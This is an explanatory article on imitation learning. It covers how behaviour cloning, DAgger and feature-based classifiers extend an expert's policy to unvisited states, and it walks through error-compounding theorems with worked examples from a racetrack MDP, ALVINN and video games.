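# Generalising an expert's policy to states never seen in the demonstrations

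## An expert's policy is known only where the expert went

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of an expert. The expert might be a person driving a car, or a slow but reliable algorithm solving a planning problem. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists as one attraction of the approach that the trained program can respond to situations the expert never covered, provided these "share structural similarities" with situations the expert did cover. The recordings cover a small part of what the program will meet, and much of the difficulty is in determining which new situations resemble which recorded ones, and in what respect.

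### A car on a small track

Boularias (2010) tested imitation methods on a simulated racetrack in a doctoral thesis at Université Laval, *Predictive Representations For Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. The racetrack has few enough states to count, which makes it a good example for defining terms.

A *state* is everything about the situation at one moment that affects what happens next. On the racetrack, it is the car's position and speed. Along each of the two axes, the car can stand still or move slowly or fast in either direction, which gives 25 combinations of speeds. The larger of the thesis's first two tracks has 5,900 states, and so 236 positions. An *action* is what the driver does at one step, and there are five: speed up or slow down along either axis, or do nothing.

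The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and action. Boularias made the car unreliable, so an attempt to change speed works nine times in ten when the car is slow but only half the time when it is fast. If the attempt fails, the speed doesn't change. If a move would take the car off the road, the car stays where it is and its speed drops to zero. The *reward* is a number attached to each step: 5 for an ordinary step, 0 for a step that would leave the road, and 200 for reaching the finish line. States, actions, dynamics and rewards make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard model of sequential choice. Its central assumption is that the present state is enough to predict the future, without knowing how the car got there.

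A *policy* is a rule giving the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in one run. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward that the policy can expect from there onward:

V(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a discount factor slightly below one. The racetrack has γ = 0.99, so when the finish line is 20 steps away, the 200 points for reaching it count as about 164. A planner therefore chooses the shorter route.

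A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of the expert, a sequence of states with the action taken in each. The learner receives demonstrations but no rewards. The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which treats the problem as supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) formulates behaviour cloning as choosing the policy π, from some class of policies, that minimises the average of ℓ(π(s), a) over all recorded pairs of state s and action a, where ℓ is a penalty for disagreeing with the expert. The average includes only visited states, the ones that appear in the demonstrations.

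### What ten demonstrations leave out

Each demonstration on the 5,900-state track lasts 20 steps, and Boularias gave the learner between 2 and 12 of them. Ten demonstrations contain 200 state-action pairs, so they cover at most 200 states, about 3.4% of the total. The actual number is lower because every run starts at the same position and the early stretches overlap. Visiting every state would take at least 295 demonstrations.

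In each of the other 5,700 states, the learner can choose from five actions, and the recordings alone rule out none of them. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state, at least 5 to the power of 5,700 fixed policies agree with it at every recorded step, a number with nearly 4,000 digits. The learner's choice among these policies must therefore depend on something other than the recordings, such as the form of the neural network, the features its designer chose, knowledge of the dynamics, or a guess about what the expert was trying to achieve.

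The 3.4% exaggerates the practical gap, because many of the missing states are ones that no competent driver, and no decent copy of one, would ever enter, such as racing at full speed back towards the start. But a large volume of recordings can make the gap look smaller than it is. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a policy in a driving simulator on about 3.3 hours of recordings, collected so as to balance left turns, right turns and straight crossings at junctions. Even so, 89% of the quarter-second windows that the network trained on showed straight driving, since a 30-second clip of a turn consists mostly of approaching the junction and leaving it. The policy makes 20 decisions a second, so a one-minute drive has a horizon of 1,200 decisions, any of which could take the car into a state that the recordings barely cover.

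How often the learner reaches unvisited states is a separate question from what it should do there. Copying the expert more closely makes the learner reach such states less often, but gives no guidance about how to act in the ones it still reaches. A good rule for choosing actions in unvisited states may not make visits to them any rarer, but it reduces the harm they do. A car that never left its 200 recorded states would drive well even if the actions stored for the other 5,700 were absurd. If the same car started from a new position, it would need a sensible action at the first step.

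### How a learner gets there

Chance alone will regularly take even a flawless copy of the expert to states that a handful of recordings missed. A driver on the racetrack who attempts ten speed changes at low speed has about a 35% probability that all ten will work. A new starting point has the same effect, and the car starts at random positions on the thesis's second track, which has 5,100 states. Given enough runs, the expert would reach these states too, so more demonstrations will eventually cover them.

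The learner's own errors can take it to states the expert never visited. Suppose the copy brakes one step later than the expert before a bend. It reaches the wall at a speed the expert never had there, and no recording shows what to do next. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's by its usual name, *covariate shift*. One mistake in an unfamiliar state makes another more likely, which the literature calls *compounding error*. More demonstrations from the same skilled driver may not help, because the driver's skill keeps such states out of the recordings. Spencer and colleagues point out that a learner has effectively no way to recover if it strays into a state the expert never visits.

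Larger models have not eliminated the problem. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines, every variant of behaviour cloning it reviews has this problem, because training covers the demonstrated states but not those that the policy's own errors produce. The survey recommends looking for the cause of a failure in data coverage, training choices and the shift between training and use, rather than in supervised learning itself. It notes that learning from offline human demonstrations has solved tasks on which the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison failed.

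Finally, the setting itself can change, for example when someone rebuilds a corner of the track or sends the cars round the other way. The recordings then come from a different MDP from the learner's, and a state that looks familiar may call for a different action. Recording more laps on the old track can't reveal this. Robots that work outside a factory routinely face such changes. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) treat novel situations as inevitable for these robots and consider it impossible to list them all in advance.

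### ALVINN and the missing views

Dean Pomerleau encountered most of these difficulties at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990, while working with a converted Chevrolet van. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network that took in a 30 by 32 pixel camera image of the road and put out a steering direction. In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, although the system is known for learning to drive by watching a person. The scenes showed the road from many positions and angles, each paired with the turn that would bring the van to the road centre seven metres ahead. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau already hoped to train on real driving, and saw that the network would need examples of returning to the road centre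 after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) described a later version that trained while a person drove the van at about four miles an hour, with the camera image as input and the person's steering as the label. Five minutes of training was enough. But the person steered down the middle of the road, as good drivers do, so the camera never recorded the view from near the edge, and the network got no examples of steering back.

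Pomerleau generated the missing views in software, shifting and rotating each camera image to make 14 more. These showed the road as it would have looked from up to 1.25 metres to either side, with the van turned by up to six degrees. Perspective geometry made the transformation precise because the camera's position relative to the ground was known. The driver had supplied no steering labels for the new images, so Pomerleau calculated them by assuming that a displaced driver would still aim for the same point, a fixed distance ahead, and choosing the steering that would take the van there. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau's fuller account the following year, used only sideways shifts, seven to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres. The training set was a rolling store of 200 images, with 15 replaced at each round,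 which kept a long straight stretch from crowding out the bends. A network trained this way could drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles an hour, including on parts of the road that were not in its training data.

The shifted images thus answered both questions, but the second answer, what to do a metre off the centre line, came from Pomerleau's inference about the driver's aim rather than from the demonstrations. That inference is very safe on an open road, but it doesn't help where no shift of an existing image can produce the view. Fast training makes such cases more common. According to *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, a later paper on the system, a typical four-minute run includes few if any passing cars, and meeting one afterwards can result in erratic driving.

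Pomerleau trained one network to drive the van on a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from one side of the road to the other on the way back. When Pomerleau inspected the network's hidden units, he found that they detected the road itself only weakly and relied heavily on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. This is a single incident, diagnosed afterwards, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. Still, extra views from off the centre line could not have prevented it, because they would all have shown the ditch on the right.

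### The claim of Boularias and Chaib-draa

Boularias cites ALVINN as the best-known example of direct imitation, which learns a map from a state's features to an action. Boularias sees a serious drawback in all such methods, which is that they can learn only "reactive policies", where the action depends on the features of the present state, regardless of which states may follow. The established alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the expert's behaviour and plans with it. Boularias and Chaib-Draa studied imitation learning, also called apprenticeship learning, when the demonstrations cover a small part of a large state space. Their paper *Apprenticeship learning via soft local homomorphisms* (2010) proposes a way to extend the expert's policy to the unvisited regions.

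Boularias explains the reasoning behind that work in the thesis that incorporates it. The main question of the field is how to generalise the expert's policy to states absent from the demonstrations. Earlier work tried to answer it by reducing each state to a short vector of features and classifying states by those features. Boularias argues that this is inadequate because immediate features alone cannot account for a function as complicated as an expert's policy.

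An *immediate feature* is a measured property of the present state alone, such as the car's speed or its distance from the wall ahead. Two states on a racetrack can have the same speed and distance even though the road bends left in one and right in the other. The expert steers differently in the two, so no rule that uses only these features can be right in both. This problem is called *aliasing*. To address it, Boularias and Chaib-draa propose treating two states as similar when the dynamics around them match, meaning that the same actions lead to corresponding places.

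Read literally, the claim is too strong. A policy is by definition a function of the present state, so a list of features long enough to identify the state exactly can always express what the expert does. Such a list would be useless for generalising, since no two states would ever match. The claim has to be about short lists, which group states together, and an opponent can always reply that the list was badly chosen and needed one more feature, such as the direction of the next bend. Boularias also concedes in the thesis that the method "lacks a theoretical guarantee beyond the intuition" and that control is local and reactive in most states, most obviously when avoiding an obstacle. The exceptions are certain critical states where even the local dynamics fail to explain the best action, and Boularias left the problem of identifying them to future work.

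## Proofs of how errors grow outside the demonstrated states

A learner that copies the expert correctly in 99 of every 100 states the expert visits may still perform badly, because its errors compound. Theorems proved since 2010 give different rates for how the loss in performance grows with the length of the run, because they make different assumptions. In some, the loss grows with the square of the length, in one it doesn't grow at all, and in another it grows exponentially.

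### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the errors of behaviour cloning can compound, with a bound that grows quadratically in the horizon H. To derive the bound, suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let the *shortfall* be the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the H steps of an expert's run.

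Until its first mistake, the learner takes the same actions as the expert and so passes through the same states with the same probabilities. The chance that it has made a mistake by a given step is at most the sum of its error rates up to that step, and this sum never exceeds Hε. After a mistake the learner could be anywhere, so the proof assumes the worst, a loss of one full point at every remaining step. The expected loss at any single step is then at most Hε, and adding up the H steps gives

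shortfall ≤ H²ε.

Take ε = 0.01 and H = 100. A learner that recovers at once, so that each mistake spoils only the step where it happens, has 100 × 0.01 = 1 bad step on average. A learner that never recovers makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and then loses that step and all the later ones, H − t + 1 in total. Its expected number of bad steps is

Hε + (H−1)ε(1−ε) + … + ε(1−ε)^(H−1) ≈ 37.

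*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses this sum to explain the quadratic bound. The learner has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake during the run, and when it does, it loses about 59 steps on average. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Error rate ε | Horizon H | Bad steps if the learner recovers at once | Bad steps if it never recovers | Bound H²ε |
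|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 2 | 114 | 400 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

When errors are rare, doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the damage. At an error rate of 1%, doubling the length only triples the damage, because the number of bad steps is already approaching the length of the run. The bound of 400 bad steps is true but useless for a run of 200 steps, which can't contain more than 200 bad ones.

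Most real tasks lie between the two extremes. If each mistake causes at most k bad steps, the total number of bad steps is at most kHε, so a learner that takes 10 steps to recover has at most 10 bad steps in the first example. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, therefore recommends thinking of the horizon as the time over which one mistake can propagate, which may be much shorter than the number of decisions in the task.

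The quadratic growth does occur in some tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Its formula matches a process where one error makes all the following predictions wrong until a second error cancels it. For ε = 0.01 and 100 items, the formula gives about 29 wrong predictions.

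However, examples like this take the error rate as given. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the MDP Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth contains a policy that does very badly, but that nothing would lead a learner to it. Behaviour cloning copies the expert perfectly on that MDP after a single demonstration. So in 2020 it was still unknown how fast the error rate falls as demonstrations accumulate, and whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the quadratic growth.

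### Bounding the chance of an unvisited state

Rajaraman and colleagues answered both questions for MDPs with a finite number of states, S. Their learner receives N demonstrations, copies the expert in every visited state and acts arbitrarily in the rest. The policy may change from step to step, so a demonstration that passes through a state at step 3 gives no information about how to act there at step 7.

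If the expert is deterministic, this learner can only go wrong in a state that no demonstration visited at that step. Suppose the expert is in some state at step t with probability p. All N demonstrations miss it with probability (1−p)^N, so the state contributes p(1−p)^N to the learner's error rate. This product is small for common states, because the demonstrations almost certainly include them, and for very rare states, because p itself is small. It is largest at p = 1/(N+1), where the N demonstrations visit the state about once on average, and its value there is at most 4/(9N). Adding up all S states gives an error rate of at most 4S/(9N), and the quadratic bound then limits the shortfall to order SH²/N.

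When the expert randomises, the learner plays each action in a recorded state with the same frequency as the expert did there, and picks an action at random in every other state. The bound grows by a factor of log N and doesn't depend on the number of available actions.

On the racetrack with 5,900 states, ten demonstrations give a bound of about 262 on an error rate that can't exceed 1. The bound is uninformative until it falls below 1, which takes more than 2,600 demonstrations. The real error rate is much lower because states that the expert never enters add nothing to the sum, but the theorem must hold for every MDP with S states, including those where the expert enters all of them.

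### An MDP where one wrong guess ends the run

To prove that no algorithm can do better in general, Rajaraman and colleagues constructed an MDP with one common state, many rare states and one bad state. The expert's action earns one point and sends the learner to a new state drawn at random, while every other action sends it to the bad state, where it stays and earns nothing. They chose the expert's action independently at random for each state and step.

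In a numerical example, the learner has 999 flawless demonstrations, two actions and a horizon of 100 steps. At each step, each of 100 rare states comes up with probability 1/1,000, and a common state comes up the other 90% of the time. A given rare state is missing from all 999 demonstrations at a given step with probability 0.37, so the learner meets a state it has never seen about 3.7% of the time. Half its guesses there are wrong, and each wrong guess effectively ends the run. The learner therefore earns about 45 points out of 100 on average, even though it copies every demonstration correctly.

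No other algorithm would do better, because the expert's action in one state reveals nothing about its action in another. Letting the learner question the expert during N practice runs doesn't help either. If the learner departs from the expert's advice, it falls into the bad state and learns nothing more in that run. It therefore learns most by following the expert, which produces an ordinary demonstration.

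Knowing the dynamics does help. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm, MIMIC-MD, for a learner that knows exactly where each action leads. It splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert in every state that the first half visits. From the second half, it estimates how often the expert takes each action in each state on runs that visit any state the first half missed. It then chooses actions for the remaining states so that its own runs would produce the same frequencies, which it can calculate from the dynamics. Choosing these actions is hard in general, because it requires minimising a function built from polynomials of degree H.

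The next table gives the resulting rates for a deterministic expert, leaving out constant factors.

| What the learner has | Shortfall that some algorithm achieves | Shortfall that no algorithm can avoid in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | SH²/N | SH²/N |
| An expert to question during N runs | SH²/N | SH²/N |
| Demonstrations and the exact dynamics | the smaller of SH^(3/2)/N and H√(S/N) | SH/N |

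For a horizon of 100, replacing H² with H^(3/2) reduces the bound tenfold. Part of the loss remains even when the learner knows the dynamics perfectly. In the MDP used to prove the last lower bound, the learner never leaves its starting state. If that state is missing from the demonstrations, the learner has to guess the expert's action there at every step, and knowing the dynamics doesn't help.

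### When the horizon drops out

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth disappears under assumptions that many applications come closer to meeting. They analysed behaviour cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a policy by log(1/π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the probability it gives to the expert's recorded action a in state s. For a deterministic expert and a finite class of policies Π, their bound on the shortfall is of order

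R · log|Π| / N,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and R is the largest total reward that a run can earn. The horizon doesn't appear in it. This requires the class to contain the expert's policy, an assumption that theorists call *realisability*. R must also stay fixed as runs get longer, as it does if the only reward is one point for finishing, and so must the size of the class, which usually means using the same policy at every step.

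For a deterministic expert and deterministic policies, a short argument gives the same rate. A policy that disagrees with the expert at some step in a fraction δ of the expert's runs agrees with all N demonstrations with probability (1−δ)^N, which is less than e^(−δN). If N is large enough, probably no policy with a sizeable δ will match all the demonstrations, even if there are many candidates. With a million policies and 100 demonstrations, one can be 95% sure that every policy that matches them all departs from the expert in at most 17% of runs. Such a policy loses at most R on each of those runs, so its shortfall is at most 0.17R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

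The older analysis first bounded the error rate per step and then assumed that every error ruins the rest of the run. Each part can be exact in some task, but the two worst cases cannot occur together. Compounding does the most damage when errors are spread out, one per run. A policy that errs this way disagrees with the expert in many runs, so a few demonstrations are enough to reveal its errors. The policy in the first example, with ε = 0.01 over 100 steps, makes a mistake in 63% of runs. Its chance of matching ten demonstrations is about one in 23,000.

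If each step can earn a point, R equals H and the shortfall grows linearly with the horizon. The shortfall grows quadratically again if the learner needs a separate policy for every step, because log|Π| then also grows in proportion to H. Rajaraman and colleagues study this setting, so the two results agree. In the MDP with the trap, suppose the expert's action in each rare state were the same at every step. The 999 demonstrations would contain 99,900 draws, so each rare state would appear about 100 times and the learner would almost certainly have seen them all.

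The size of the class matters as much as its contents. A class containing every possible fixed policy for the racetrack includes the expert's. But with five actions in each of 5,900 states, the logarithm of its size is about 9,500, and the bound guarantees nothing without more demonstrations than that. A small class gives a strong guarantee because choosing it rules out most possible behaviours in unvisited states before the learner has seen any demonstrations.

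Randomness in the expert's choices makes the task harder. Foster and colleagues proved that the quadratic dependence is then unavoidable in general when every step can earn a point, even with the same policy at each step. Removing it requires further conditions, such as the expert being able to recover from a wrong action with little loss of reward.

Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on two standard tasks whose length they could vary, a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*, with experts trained by reinforcement learning. They rescaled the rewards so that runs of different lengths were comparable. For a given number of demonstrations, the walker's shortfall was about the same at every horizon from 50 to 500 steps, and the shortfall in *BeamRider* shrank slightly as the horizon grew from 50 to 300. Small language-generation experiments gave a less clear result.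 Foster and colleagues still expect behaviour cloning to be unstable in some real applications, and regard the usual theoretical assumptions as too coarse to explain when.

### Continuous actions

The proofs so far count an error whenever the learner's action differs from the expert's, which is a problem for actions that can take any value, such as steering angles. If the expert steers 3.1 degrees and the learner 3.1001, that counts as an error, and a learner estimating angles from examples will almost never match one exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple example in which a learner sees n exact samples of a reasonably smooth function. It can get within about 1/n of the right value on average and still be wrong with probability 1 if only an exact match counts. Then ε = 1, and the bound H²ε guarantees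 nothing. Rounding the angles to a finite list makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can grow during the run.

How fast they grow depends on the dynamics. One would expect little trouble in a *stable* system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, as a marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. Simchowitz and colleagues assumed that the system is stable when left alone and also when the expert controls it, and that the dynamics and the expert's policy are smooth. They proved that some systems of this kind still defeat every learner that produces a smooth policy whose action depends only on the present state, with at most a fixed amount of added noise. The error in use is at least of order

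1.05^H × (the error achievable on the expert's states),

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor is about 130 for a horizon of 100 and about 17,000 for 200.

The proof considers two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner doesn't have enough data to tell which system it is in. Both systems are stable when left alone, so doing nothing would be safe, but neither expert does that. A smooth policy that imitates well on the demonstrated states must therefore destabilise one of the systems, where small deviations then grow at every step. The argument doesn't depend on how the learner arrived at its policy, so it also covers inverse reinforcement learning and offline reinforcement learning, as long as the learner has no further contact with the system.

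If the learner knew the dynamics, it could consider only policies that keep the system stable, and errors would no longer grow exponentially. This and the improvement from H² to H^(3/2) in finite MDPs give some support to Boularias and Chaib-draa's idea that a learner should use what it knows about the dynamics. The support is indirect because neither proof uses the dynamics to decide which states resemble each other.

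This particular construction also fails if any of the restrictions on the policy is dropped. One way to drop a restriction is *action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. Another is to use a diffusion policy, which draws its action from a learned distribution whose shape can change from state to state. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated the system from their proof and found that ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. Sending random commands, or none, eventually did better than all the learned policies, because a stable system removes those errors by itself.

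Even plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the space around the expert's trajectories. Pomerleau's shifted camera images for ALVINN supplied roughly this kind of spread. For some systems that are unstable without control, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth from demonstrations alone. The follow-up paper *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) focuses on the two remedies in its title and cites the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues as definitive evidence that changing the learning procedure alone can't solve the problem.

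These are all worst-case results. An exponential lower bound proves that the error grows exponentially in some systems, but it doesn't show how common those systems are. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also has continuous actions, and its shortfall didn't grow with the horizon.

### When no available policy matches the expert

The horizon-free bound also requires the policy class to contain the expert's policy. Bagnell considers this requirement far too strict in general. A human driver's steering depends on things the camera doesn't record, and no network of a given size will reproduce it exactly.

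*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines the case where the policy class does not contain the expert's policy, in language modelling as well as imitation. Next-token prediction, the standard way to train a language model, is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Because of the mismatch between the expert and the class, even the best policy in the class has some error. The trained policy's error can be larger than this by a factor of order H, the horizon, and the paper's results make it unlikely that any efficient algorithm could do substantially better in the worst case. It is still partly open whether access to the expert during training could remove this factor. The paper also questions whether its additive measure of mismatch is meaningful for training language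 models.

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies the same problem in interactive methods, which let the learner run its own policy during training. It includes experiments on continuous control tasks to find the best states from which to restart the learner.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own states

The best-known interactive method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

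1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches, including the ones where it is lost.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action it would take there. The learner's policy keeps control of the run, so the labels don't affect where it goes.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, and train a new policy on the whole set.
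5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In an optional variant, the expert controls a fraction of the steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with states a better policy would never reach.

The guarantee relies on measuring errors in the states that the learner reaches. Let ε′ be its error rate there, and let u be the largest shortfall that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the learner controls a whole run, and the expert then takes over one step earlier each time, starting with the last step. Each change reduces the shortfall by at most u times the learner's error rate at that step, so the total shortfall over H steps is at most uHε′. When the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the shortfall grows at most linearly with the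 horizon. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as H, and the bound is again quadratic.

It remains to show that ε′ is small. Retraining on all the data so far is a *no-regret* procedure under suitable conditions on the loss function. This means that over many rounds, the average loss of the successive policies approaches that of the single policy that would have done best on all the rounds together. Since each policy's loss comes from states that it reached itself, at least one of the policies must do nearly that well in its own states. With unlimited data in each round, Ross and colleagues need a number of rounds of order uH, up to logarithmic factors, to guarantee

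shortfall ≤ uHε_N + a constant,

where ε_N is the error of the best single policy on everything collected. Bagnell describes the guarantee as a choice between two outcomes. Either the method finds a good policy, or the collected data become too hard for any policy in the class to fit.

The main experiment used *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, on a floating track where the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the steering. The learner chose a steering position five times a second, using a linear function of the colours in a 25 by 19 pixel image. Each round added one lap, about 1,000 labelled images. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed a recovery. Bagnell puts behaviour cloning's failures at three to four per lap. SMILe, an earlier interactive method by Ross and Bagnell that gradually mixes learned policies,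 still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

The second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, shows more clearly what the extra labels contributed. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right against one. The cloned policy often got stuck there, and more demonstrations didn't help. DAgger's early policies got stuck there too, but the planner then labelled those states, and later policies learned to get out of them. The stages were about 4,250 units long. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples each, DAgger's policies travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage, or 3,030 when the planner shared control in the early rounds.

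The kart results seem to contradict Foster and colleagues, whose bound for behaviour cloning falls steadily as demonstrations accumulate. The experiment probably violated their assumptions, because the steering was continuous and a linear function of 475 pixels almost certainly can't reproduce a person's steering exactly. Bagnell reports that a linear policy is perfectly adequate for driving the track, so some linear policies drive well even if none matches the demonstrator. When a policy can't match the expert everywhere, the choice of training states matters a great deal, because the policy has to be accurate in the states it will actually reach.

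DAgger needs many labels from the expert. Twenty laps of the kart track require about 20,000, or more than an hour of steering by someone whose steering has no effect on the kart. Most human experts could not label 100,000 *Mario* states, as the planner could. The learner also has to make mistakes before the expert can label the states they lead to. These mistakes are harmless in a video game but can cause a crash on the road, so robot builders have developed several ways for the expert to intervene earlier. Language-model developers use a related method, on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades text that the learner has written.

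With a limited number of runs per round, DAgger's general guarantee requires on the order of H² rounds, or about a million for a 1,000-step lap, although 15 were enough in the experiments. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that interaction has no benefit in the worst case for finite MDPs with a different policy at each step. Foster and colleagues proved the same for policies shared across steps, unless one assumes more about the policy class. DAgger also can't remove aliasing, and where aliasing occurs, no number of labels will reduce ε_N to zero.

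### Which action is right in an unvisited state

In DAgger, the expert demonstrates the right action in unvisited states, so the learner doesn't have to infer it. The theorems about fixed sets of demonstrations cover learners that cannot ask the expert for more. Rajaraman and colleagues bound how often the learner meets an unvisited state, and they let a learner that doesn't know the dynamics act arbitrarily there. Foster and colleagues assume that the expert's policy belongs to a limited class, so that agreement with the expert on the recorded runs makes disagreement unlikely on new runs from the same starting conditions. Neither bound applies if the car starts somewhere the expert never started.

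Rajaraman and colleagues note that the probability of recording a given set of demonstrations doesn't depend on what the expert would have done in states it never visited. Every deterministic policy that agrees with a deterministic expert at all the recorded steps therefore has the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood gives no way to choose between them.

In the MDP with the trap, the expert's action in each state is random and independent of all the others, so the demonstrations don't reveal what the expert would do in an unseen state. The lower bounds therefore don't show that choosing an action in an unseen state is hopeless when the expert's behaviour follows a pattern. Real drivers, for example, brake before most sharp bends, and a learner that has seen them do it at ten bends has good reason to brake at the eleventh if it can recognise that this bend is like the others.

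## Classifying states by their features

The simplest way to decide whether a new bend resembles a recorded one is to measure both and compare the measurements. The designer picks a few features, such as the distance to the wall ahead, the car's speed and the curvature of the road, and describes each state s by the list of their values, φ(s). As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* describes, the program then splits the demonstrations into single steps and pools them, discarding their order. Behaviour cloning trains a *classifier* on the pooled examples to predict the expert's action from φ(s) instead of the full state. The trained classifier returns an action for any state whose features it receives, including states that the expert never visited.

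Human experts may choose their actions in a similar way. Hahn and Zoubir (2017), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making*, give the example of a driver who can observe the position, speed and acceleration of every nearby car, as well as the road and the weather. They suggest that the driver bases decisions on a small part of this information, such as the time it would take to reach the other cars.

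### What each classifier counts as similar

The *k-nearest neighbours* method stores all the examples. For a new state, it finds the k examples with the closest feature values and takes a vote among their actions. The result depends on how the designer measures closeness.

Suppose a car is 12 metres from a wall and moving at 8 metres per second, and the demonstrations contain two states. In one, the expert was 13 metres away at 3 metres per second and drove on. In the other, the expert was 20 metres away at 8 metres per second and braked. Measured by straight-line distance between features, the car's state is 5.1 from the slow example and 8 from the fast one, so the car copies the slow example and drives on. If the designer records speeds in kilometres per hour instead, the distances become 18 and 8, and the car brakes. Boularias dropped straight-line distance for the racetrack because it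 covered only the car's position, not its speed.

When actions are continuous, the method can average them instead of voting. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation* (2021) applied this to robots, with features from an image network trained separately from the actions. *DiffClone* (2024) gives the formula:

â = Σ exp(−‖e − eᵢ‖²) aᵢ / Σ exp(−‖e − eᵢ‖²)

Here e is the list of features for the new image, and eᵢ and aᵢ are the features and action of the i-th neighbour. A neighbour at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. The formula assumes that similar images call for similar actions. If one neighbour steers 20 degrees left around a post and an equally close one steers 20 degrees right, the average is 0 degrees, which leads straight into the post.

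A *large-margin classifier* learns a score q(s, a) for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest score. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, describe its training as minimising the average, over all recorded steps, of

max over a of [q(sᵢ, a) + l(a)] − q(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the expert's action, and l(a) is 0 for that action and 1 for any other. If the expert brakes, and braking scores 2.0 while driving on scores 1.4, the step contributes 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4. It contributes nothing once braking leads by a full point. For this classifier, two states are similar if they lie on the same side of a boundary, however far apart they are. When the scores are weighted sums of the features, the boundary is flat. Piot and colleagues instead built the scores from 30 decision trees, which choose their own thresholds.

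A neural network learns its own features. Its early layers turn the raw input, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers, and its last layer uses that list to choose an action. The network treats two images as similar if their lists are close, even if few of their pixels match. But training only rewards predicting the expert's action at the recorded steps, so the network may come to rely on any property that happened to predict the action in those steps, as ALVINN did with the ditch.

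Even a large network may use its features mainly to look up the nearest example. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of a robot arm grasping a cup, with the cup in a different place each time. When they put the cup between the recorded places, the policy closely reproduced one of the four nearest demonstrations instead of blending them. It also reproduced a demonstration when they replaced one of the camera images with a picture of a cat or a dog.

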